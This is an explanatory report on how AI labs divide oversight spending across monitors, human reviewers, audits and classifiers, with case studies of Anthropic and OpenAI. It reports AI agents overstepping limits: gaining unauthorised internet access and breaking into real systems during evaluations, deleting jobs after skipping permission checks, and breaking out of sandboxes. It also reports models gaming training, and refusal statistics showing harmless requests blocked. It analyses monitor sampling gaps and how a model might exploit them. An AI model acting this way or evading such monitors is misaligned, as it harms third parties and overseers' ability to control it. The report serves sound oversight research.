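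H. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* extended the multiplier method to choices like these in the 1960s. The overseer sets a price for each unit of a scarce resource, picks whatever gives the most benefit after subtracting the cost of the resources used, and adjusts the price until the total fits the budget. Any solution found this way is optimal, but the method may not find one. A reply in *Letters to the Editor* (1965) described simple cases in which the method could not reach even a reasonable approximation.

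A lab with four options has only 16 combinations, so it can work out how much each would cost and how many violations it would catch. Adding up the options' separate figures can give the wrong totals, because the options affect one another. For example, after the lab loosens the strong monitor, reviewers dismiss about twice as many transcripts, but those contain hardly any more violations. The second reviewer's cost per extra violation caught therefore rises from $2,800 to $5,200.

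### How far to trust the estimates

Organisations usually know the average return on their spending but have to guess the return on the next dollar. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, faced this problem when it studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divides its examinations of tax returns. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2012) found that examinations by post brought in $7 per dollar spent, and face-to-face ones $1.80. It calculated that shifting $124 million towards more productive types of examination and groups of taxpayers could raise another $1 billion a year if these averages held for the additional cases. GAO warned that they might not, because the IRS may examine the most promising tax returns first. GAO later reported that in August 2020 the IRS began using estimates of marginal revenue and cost to divide some of its postal examinations.

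Marginal returns can also be higher than average ones. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) uses a 40% fall in the rate of face-to-face examinations to test whether the IRS cut the least productive ones first. If it had, revenue per hour from the rest should have risen, but it stayed about the same, so the dropped examinations had been roughly as productive as those the IRS kept. About 27% of costs were fixed, so an additional examination cost less than the average one. For the top 1% of earners, the return was $4.25 per dollar on average and $5.82 at the margin.

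A lab can estimate the marginal value of its reviewers and monitors from seeded tests and from cases near the bottom of the queue. It has far less evidence about audits. If an audit's true chance of finding an uncovered stream is 10%, the lab would need 29 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those would cost $580,000, and the systems would change long before the lab had finished. The lab still needs some estimate of that chance because, with an ordinary stream, the audit is a better purchase than the second reviewer only if the chance is above about 2.7%.

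A successful audit doesn't settle whether another is worth paying for either. Finding the largest gap should leave less for the next audit to find, but it also suggests that the lab's list of streams is unreliable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic drew the second conclusion from its contractor gap.

The audit's top ranking is itself a reason for caution. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the best estimate will turn out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the top-ranked option is more likely to have been overestimated. The paper recommends combining each estimate with prior expectations, which adjusts the least certain estimates the most. The lab should therefore treat $530 as optimistic. This favors buying one audit and learning from it over buying several at once.

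### Keeping a reserve for incidents

If the lab schedules every reviewer hour, an incident will displace other work. The cheapest reserve is a group of reviewers who do second reading and random checks in ordinary weeks, since that work can wait, and switch to the incident's flags when one begins. Second reading finds about one violation per 35 hours, while the same reviewers would find almost one an hour during an incident if half of its flags are real. The only benefit of keeping them idle until then would be a faster start.

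Some alarms do need immediate review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a shortage of staff delays research instead of letting a possible violation continue. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take 168 hours a week and, at $80 an hour, cost about $13,400. That is more than half of what the hypothetical lab spends on review, though whoever is on duty could read ordinary cases between alarms.

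Larger problems require people from elsewhere in the company. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. A lab that expects to borrow staff for case review should train them in advance.

### Revising the split

Three signs suggest that the current split is out of date:

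- **The queue keeps growing.** Cases are arriving faster than reviewers can read them. The lab should consider tightening the last monitor before it loosens anything or shortens reviews.
- **Precision falls.** If the number of flags has risen, the monitors are probably raising more false alarms. If it hasn't, either violations have become rarer or the checkers are missing more of them, and seeded tests can help to tell which.
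- **Someone outside reports an incident first.** The lab should check coverage before recall. After the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

A new type of failure may call for a new checker instead of more money for an old one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a long-running model failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

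When one of these signs appears, or every quarter if none does, the lab can revise the split as follows:

1. Set aside a minimum for random checks and audits, because estimates of their value are too weak to justify stopping them.
2. Use seeded tests to find the stage that loses the most violations.
3. List the possible changes, including cuts, and count the work that each one creates for later stages.
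4. Estimate the harm prevented per dollar as a range, and ignore differences smaller than the uncertainty.
5. Move 5% to 10% of the budget from the worst use to the best. GAO's hypothetical shift was just under 8% of spending on examinations.
6. Try uncertain options on a small scale. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a policy that learns where human labels are most useful while it spends them. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one test and 4.5% fewer in another.
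7. Judge the result by seeded tests rather than the weekly catch. Loosening a monitor adds about four catches a week, while chance alone can easily move the total by eight or nine.

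## How labs divide checking of their own agents and training

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes in detail how the lab divides the checking of its own agents, including which monitor reads which traffic, how much of it the monitor reads, and how many cases reach a person. Incidents from the same year give some evidence of how well this division worked.

### Two monitors and five sampling rates

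Anthropic runs two AI monitors over records of what its agents have already done. One is an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which reads only the agent's output. The other, Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which usually includes the agent's whole session so far, so it has much more to read. Both monitors look for deception, sabotage of the assigned task, actions that weaken security and attempts to hide activity, among other things.

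The sampling rates below come from ai.rud.is and from the passages of the report that thezvi quotes. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools, for example to run commands or edit files. A step is one model output. The last column assumes random sampling.

| Traffic | Monitor | Share read | Violating steps needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | 100% | 1 |
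| Tool use that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently | 15,000 |

Opus 4.8 also reads everything that Opus 4.6 flags. According to ai.rud.is, Opus 4.8 eventually reads about half of the text from agent scaffolds. This is more than the 25% sampled, probably because each prompt repeats the earlier steps.

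This repetition makes sampling a small fraction of steps more useful than it looks. If an agent takes 100 more steps after a violation, a 0.2% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of those steps, and the prompt for that step would show the violation. Sampling is least likely to catch an agent that stops right after the violation.

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would attack more than once and so give itself away. In the two best-covered streams, a handful of attempts would be enough for that to happen, but in the stream sampled at 0.2%, it would take hundreds of violating steps or long sessions. Thezvi raises a different doubt, that an attempt might not look very different from the minor misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate.

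In addition to offline monitoring, Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or behind classifiers that can block an action. An AI model also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

### From flags to 50 transcripts a week

After the monitors flag a case, a second stage filters out common false alarms, and a summarising tool picks out the most concerning actions. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, then read roughly 50 transcripts a week.

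If each review takes half an hour, 50 reviews a week take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Five researchers sharing the work would read ten each. At the running example's price of $40 a review, the reading costs $2,000 a week, a thirtieth of the hypothetical lab's oversight budget.

According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's tests, the second stage cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. Applied to the roughly 100,000 flags a week that Pistillo and colleagues reported, a 185-fold cut would leave about 540, which is eleven times the number of transcripts that reach a person. If the figures are comparable, the summarising tool or some other filter must account for the remaining reduction.

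The harm from losing half of the violations at this stage depends on how many transcripts people read. Suppose the hypothetical lab replaced its strong monitor with a filter that costs the same and lets through half of the violations and one false alarm in 185. Reviewers would receive 315 transcripts a week instead of 581.

| Reviewers read | Violations caught with the strong monitor | Violations caught with the tighter filter |
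|---|---|---|
| Everything they receive | 73 | about 40 |
| 50 transcripts, picked at random | 6 | 6 |

The tighter filter is a poor choice for a lab that reads everything it forwards, because it saves only about $330 in review costs for each violation it discards. It makes almost no difference for a lab that reads 50 transcripts, because reviewers would not have reached most of the violations it discards.

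This holds only if the filter loses violations roughly at random. Thezvi makes the same point, and worries that the losses follow a pattern. A filter that always discards one type of sabotage as a common false alarm would keep every example of it from reviewers. To check for this, Anthropic would have to send seeded violations of each type through the whole pipeline and count how many reach a person. GovAI wants companies to publish this figure, among others.

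Testing whether 50 is enough would also be cheap. Reading the next 50 transcripts on the list for a month would cost about $8,000 at the running example's price. If reviewers found nothing serious in them, the limit would look sensible, at least for the cases that reach the list.

Outsiders have tested little of this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the Risk Report and could not test the monitors. The METR staff member who attacked the pipeline found no new weakness as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Thezvi first took this as good news, then reconsidered because it means the known weaknesses are worse than anything the staff member found.

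### Where the incidents happened

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet.

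The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That is a fair reading of these cases, but published incidents underrepresent the violations that monitors catch, because a violation caught early is less likely to become an incident.

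ai.rud.is writes that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in the traffic that Opus 4.8 samples at 0.2%. Anthropic's post of August 31 supports the general point without giving a rate. According to the post, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

The 0.2% figure is harder to apply to the incident that did most to raise the rating, which happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI ran that test itself and deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published the Risk Report in mid-August. The claim is plausible for the four incidents at the evaluation partner, but it is still one commentator's reading.

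Even if the figure is right, the low sampling rate may not have been the only problem. If each of the four incidents was followed by 100 more steps in its session, a 0.2% sample would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one of those steps. The monitor would then have had to flag that step, and the flag would have had to pass the second stage.

The AISI case also shows how much violation rates differ between types of activity. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28. In ten of the runs (8%), an agent acted on its own initiative against real targets on the internet. That rate is 800 times the running example's. At the running example's prices, the strong monitor could read all 122 transcripts for $61.

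The agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive computing cluster was outside the sampling scheme. It had skipped its permission checks because of outdated instructions. Anthropic believes the agent deleted the other jobs by mistake, meaning to delete only its own, but admits it can't confirm this without a record. New blocking controls would very probably have stopped the agent from skipping the checks. Offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on the most sensitive clusters.

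More cases came to light in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of behaviour, including getting around restrictions on paid or protected data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

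Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The damage was small, but a false murder tip could send detectives after an innocent person within days, and offline monitoring that takes two months would not prevent that.

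### Searching 481 million transcripts afterwards

Anthropic wanted to disclose the break-ins quickly, so it left the first search for them to an AI agent, which searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations. After that search missed the January incident, the company used a cascade to search about 481 million transcripts.

The first stage kept the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

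The first stage made the search affordable. At the strong monitor's price of $0.50 a transcript, reading 9.2 million transcripts costs $4.6 million, while reading all 481 million would cost about $240 million. Searching text for web addresses costs almost nothing by comparison.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. The incidents also resembled one another, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage looked for internet access, so the result is weak evidence that the search would catch sabotage inside Anthropic's own systems. Claude was also judging transcripts of Claude, so it may have shared the agent's blind spots.

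The serious incidents were concentrated in the first 141,000 transcripts searched, which contained three of them, or one in 47,000. Across all 481 million, the rate was one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Having the strong monitor read all 141,000 evaluation transcripts would cost about $70,000, little more than the hypothetical lab spends in a week. A lab with Anthropic's resources could easily pay that, so cost is not a good reason to check only a sample of its cybersecurity evaluations.

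### Faulty training environments

Training environments need a different kind of check because one fault can affect a model thousands of times. Anthropic began building tools to monitor training after Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to cheat on tasks and nobody noticed until late in its training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. Claude Mythos also fills in a questionnaire about each environment to judge whether the task rewards seeking power.

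A fault caught early takes much less work to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company went back to a version of the model from before it learned to do this and lost only three days of training.

By spring, faults in new environments were appearing faster than reviewers could rule on flags. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Thezvi quotes the company's estimates of the share of training episodes affected, ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview.

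That fault also weakens agent monitoring. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing, and Anthropic's monitors rely heavily on that reasoning. Spending on environment checks therefore also protects the recall of the monitors that later read transcripts.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. If 300 flags arrive each week and staff can rule on 200, 800 will be waiting after eight weeks. Staff could clear that backlog in four weeks if no new environments arrived, but it would start growing again when the freeze ended unless something else had changed.

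Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments, wrote a specification that all of them must meet, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could use it in training. It also asked the environments' owners to test and fix them during the freeze. This eased the shortage of reviewers by moving work to people who already knew the environments and had time to spare while they couldn't change anything else. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

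Reviewers still dismissed some correct flags, which is the most serious kind of mistake. In the earlier example of training environments, two flags in three are correct. If a reviewer with 90% recall dismisses a flag, the environment still has a 17% chance of being faulty. If training on a faulty environment does nine times as much damage as losing a sound one, the lab should keep out any environment with more than a 10% chance of a fault, so one reviewer's dismissal isn't enough to let one in. Two independent dismissals would lower the chance to about 2%.

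Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behaviour, though a model trained on nothing else is an extreme case. Anthropic suspects, but has not shown, that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents.

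After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some training again. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks, but Anthropic says it covered only higher-risk environments. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company explains that it wanted time to harden its sandboxes and set up real-time monitoring. It adapted its new blocking classifier for training so that models would not learn to avoid detection. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

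Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security drive that it says began in April, separate from its response to the cyber incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as one of the changes the company announced after the incidents. Researchers also joined the drive, and product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

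At 40 hours each, 150 engineers work 6,000 hours a week, which is 240 times the 25 hours needed to read 50 transcripts at half an hour each. They worked mainly on prevention, for example by reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. That may well have been the best use of their time. But Anthropic had assigned them without a complete list of the areas that needed work, and the drive did not reach evaluations, where the July incidents happened.

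### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI reports that its monitoring covers nearly all its traffic, while Anthropic read only small samples of most of its less common traffic. Both companies' worst incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where violations were most likely. OpenAI's wide average coverage didn't help there, because its monitors of model reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

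OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts more weight on containment and fast shutdown. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company introduced these measures after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident also led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

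Pistillo and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI case in which an agent kept running for hours after a person began looking into it. An immediate halt under the new system would have cut the total time from nearly three hours to under 19 minutes. A fast shutdown can't shorten the time before the monitor raises a flag, and that delay was the whole problem in Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

ITPro reports that OpenAI had already published METR's review of its incident when Anthropic announced its changes at the end of August. Anthropic was still planning an outside review at that point.

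Much less is known about Google DeepMind and Meta, because GovAI knew of published information about offline monitoring only from Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's pilot assessment also covered agents at Google and Meta, but the companies could redact private information. Comparisons of sampling rates and review capacity therefore rest on Anthropic and OpenAI, which look worse partly because they have disclosed more. GovAI's finding is not evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta check less.

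### How the practice compares with the formal results

Anthropic's pipeline follows the basic rule for cascades by running simple checks first and more intensive ones on what is left, both in the weekly monitoring and in the search of 481 million transcripts. Opus 4.8 reviews everything Opus 4.6 flags and a sample of the rest, much as the best port inspection policies chose the next sensor based on the last reading.

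The 25% rate for actions that might have serious effects is also easy to defend. If the aim is to catch a misbehaving model at least once, the value of extra sampling falls quickly. When a model makes ten independent attempts, a 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one, and reading the other 75% would add only six percentage points. If every violation caught were worth the same, the lab should instead read the riskiest stream completely before spending anything on the next one.

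By the same reasoning, 0.2% is very low for the other agent traffic. If there are ten attempts, a sample at that rate has a 2% chance of including at least one. Suppose that the two streams are equally large and equally dangerous, and the lab moves 1.8 percentage points of sampling from the well-covered stream to the other. The chance of sampling at least one attempt falls by 1.5 points in the first stream and rises by 16 in the second. The existing split is right only if the second stream is at least about eleven times as large, or its violations are correspondingly less likely or less harmful. That may be true of ordinary internal traffic, but it is clearly not true of cybersecurity evaluations, which should be a separate stream with its own rate.

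The random check on all traffic is the weakest part. It is meant to find violations where nobody suspects them, but Anthropic applies the 0.02% rate inconsistently. Even with consistent sampling and a perfect monitor, the check could find nothing when there were as many as 15,000 violating steps. Thezvi suggests giving every output some chance of being checked, however harmless it seems. Inspection game theory supports this, since an adaptive violator has an obvious reason to move to a stream that is never inspected.

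Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its coverage. It asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, and none named the ones Anthropic was worried about. This is mildly reassuring about current models, although a model that had identified those weaknesses might not disclose them. Anthropic put the details only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. Such secrecy is reasonable for a short time, but choosing what to check at random would be safer because it still works when everyone knows the probability of a check.

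Cost is one of several constraints that could justify thin coverage, since Opus 4.8 is expensive to run on long prompts. But a lab that can't afford to run a strong monitor on everything can still use a cheaper check. For example, a text search for signs of internet access could have run every week over all evaluation transcripts, with Claude reading the matches.

The shortage of reviewers is a weaker reason for limiting coverage. Wider coverage produces more flags, and people can still read only 50 transcripts. But if the pipeline ranks flags well, a new flag reaches a reviewer only by replacing a less worrying one, so wider coverage improves the selection of those 50. It does harm only if the ranking is poor or if reviewers try to keep up by reading faster.

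The best justification may be that a lab can reduce the amount of activity that needs checking. Anthropic first released Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5, only in parts of the company with better controls. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For actions that can't be undone, such measures are more useful than a higher sampling rate, because even an offline monitor that checked everything would find the damage only afterwards.

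Anthropic doesn't treat its current coverage as adequate for more capable models. Its policy calls for complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI models searching them for problems, by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Thezvi thinks the company is not close to this. Anthropic has widened its monitoring since mid-July, the period the Risk Report describes, so the published rates probably understate how much it now reads.

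## How labs divide checking of customer use

Unlike a lab's own agents, some customers mean harm, and the lab can close their accounts. Classifiers therefore screen messages as they arrive and block the worst, while slower checks look for accounts with a pattern of misuse. Staff decide serious cases and hear appeals.

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models, some fine-tuned for the purpose and others following written instructions. Several can run at once, each looking for a different type of violation. Anthropic also checks for child sexual abuse images more cheaply, by comparing the digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. Between January and June, it made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from fingerprint matches and 2,018 from a classifier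 that looks for new images, which fingerprint matching can't detect (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's account-level checks begin when an account crosses a risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity. Software then examines the account more closely, and sometimes staff do too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists responses ranging from extra monitoring and stricter filters to a ban. Milder responses let a lab act on weaker evidence. If wrongly banning someone does a tenth as much harm as missing a case of misuse, a ban makes sense once the chance of misuse exceeds about 9%. If a wrongly applied filter does a hundredth as much harm and would stop the misuse equally well, a filter makes sense above about 1%.

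### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI screens conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message is about one of these subjects. If it is, an AI model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic also uses a cascade of classifiers, but its first stage checks for harm. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm, so OpenAI's first tier should miss little, but it also sends many harmless messages, such as biology homework questions, to the second.

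OpenAI measures the two tiers together, using difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic examples. This is the right way to judge how much gets through, but the lab can't use it to decide where to spend more. If the pair catches 80% of violations, loosening the first tier will help only if that tier is missing some of the rest.

SecureBio, which works to prevent biological disasters, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The results include the model's own refusals as well as blocks.

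| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, and SecureBio's requests were typical, the newer model would refuse about 2,200 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it refused. Those refusals may be justified to withhold help with a biological weapon, but they make biologists' work harder, so OpenAI offers vetted organisations wider access.

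OpenAI's own test gave a much higher figure, with the model responding safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts even without the monitors. The two tests used different prompts and may have drawn the line between acceptable and harmful requests differently, so neither gives the recall on real attacks.

A later test shows why auditors should examine each layer separately. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the next model, tested without its separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full safeguards refused them, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even without the classifiers.

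OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help. If each request had an independent 83% chance of being refused, someone who needed five answers would have only about a 0.015% chance of getting all five on the first try. The real chance is higher because misses tend to cluster, but every refusal also adds to the evidence against the account.

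### Approving a coding agent's actions

Labs long relied on customers to review what coding tools do, but Claude Code users approve 97% of requests (93% by an earlier Anthropic count). Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier.

To compare human reviewers with its automated classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

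The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Number |
|---|---|
| Both | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, and they had to answer every request to do so. This is strong evidence against routine approval requests, but we can infer little from it about how well an engineer would do when carefully reading a few important commands. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

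The classifier is itself a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

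The second stage lets through about ten more of every 100 real unauthorised actions, but it saves a lot of human attention. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average at the first stage's false positive rate, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking the user is a good use of human attention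 in such cases, because only the user knows what they meant.

Auto mode performs much worse when authorisation is unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Neither that rate nor the 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands applies to ordinary use.

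Anthropic also paid for some outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That is a large gain from a two-week audit, and the hidden test set makes it fairly convincing.

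Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Developers could give some of the attention this frees to reviewing plans, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans before answering.

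Auto mode also adds checking for users who had stopped using approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

OpenAI involves people later. Its monitor for misaligned behaviour runs alongside the agent and can pause a conversation when it detects something serious. In some products, the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume. Users answer far fewer questions this way, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

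### Summarising an account for an analyst

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't recognise a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. Each request to click a button could be ordinary website testing, and only the overall pattern gives the fraud away. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the company's solution:

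1. An AI model condenses each exchange, which can be as long as a book, into a few hundred tokens (word fragments). The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. The model combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on how that user uses Claude and what harm could follow. The report cites representative exchanges.
3. The model gives the report a harm rating, which determines whether a person sees it.
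4. An analyst reads the report and, if it suggests a violation, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

Suppose a user has had 200 exchanges and each takes half an hour to review. Reading them all would take 100 hours, while reading the report and ten exchanges would take a little over five. The larger saving comes from users whose reports never reach an analyst.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

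If 2% of summaries leave out something important, about four of the user's 200 summaries will be incomplete. These omissions hardly matter for a click farm, where nearly every exchange contains some evidence, but they matter much more if only one exchange contains a violation. The first-stage summary may omit the crucial detail, and the second-stage summary may drop the exchange as atypical. Sumers and colleagues found the second stage reliable in practice but give no accuracy figure for it, and they note that its quality is harder to measure.

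Sumers and colleagues checked the harm ratings against analysts' judgments. But the analysts started from the same reports, so a violation missing from a report would probably be missing from the judgment too. Automation bias could further inflate the agreement. Reading some exchanges from users with harmless ratings could reveal missed violations, but they point out that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns. A lab could avoid these concerns by running seeded tests in its own staff's accounts.

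### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million for the half-year before.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
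| Share of bans overturned | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Anthropic also bans accounts for violating its commercial terms or its rules on which countries it serves, and it doesn't break the total down by reason, so the increase doesn't mean that misuse grew eightfold.

Software probably makes most ban decisions. If each review took five minutes, deciding 438,000 bans a week would take more than 900 full-time staff, while hearing 15,000 appeals would take about 32. Appeals save reviewers time because banned users identify the decisions worth rechecking.

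The share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong is uncertain because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes (0.4% of bans) if every ban that nobody appealed was correct, and 1.2 million (11%) if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true share would be higher than 0.4% because some wrongly banned users will give up or move to a competitor, but it may be lower than 11% because someone running hundreds of fake accounts may open new ones instead of appealing. Mistakes by the staff who hear appeals could put the true number outside that range.

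Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing 400 randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed, which would cost $16,000 at the running example's price. If 5% turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

The tripling of the success rate is more worrying than its level. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate as their number grew. Staff may also have become more lenient, or one faulty rule may have banned many people who then won their appeals. The totals don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how many users Anthropic should have banned but didn't, because only banned users appeal.

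### What large platforms have to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that remove a post or suspend a user to give their reasons and state whether they used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also submit these statements to a public database.

Separate periodic reports cover totals, and the European Commission requires them to include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a new common template with one section for complaints and reversed decisions and another for automated tools. The European Commission points out that the shared format makes it easy to compare the number of decisions across platforms.

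Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years. That is about 480,000 a week, compared with about 1,600 at Anthropic, but a platform's decision may concern a single post, while a ban closes a whole account. Both the 50 million and Anthropic's 42,000 leave out mistakes that nobody challenged or that the company did not admit.

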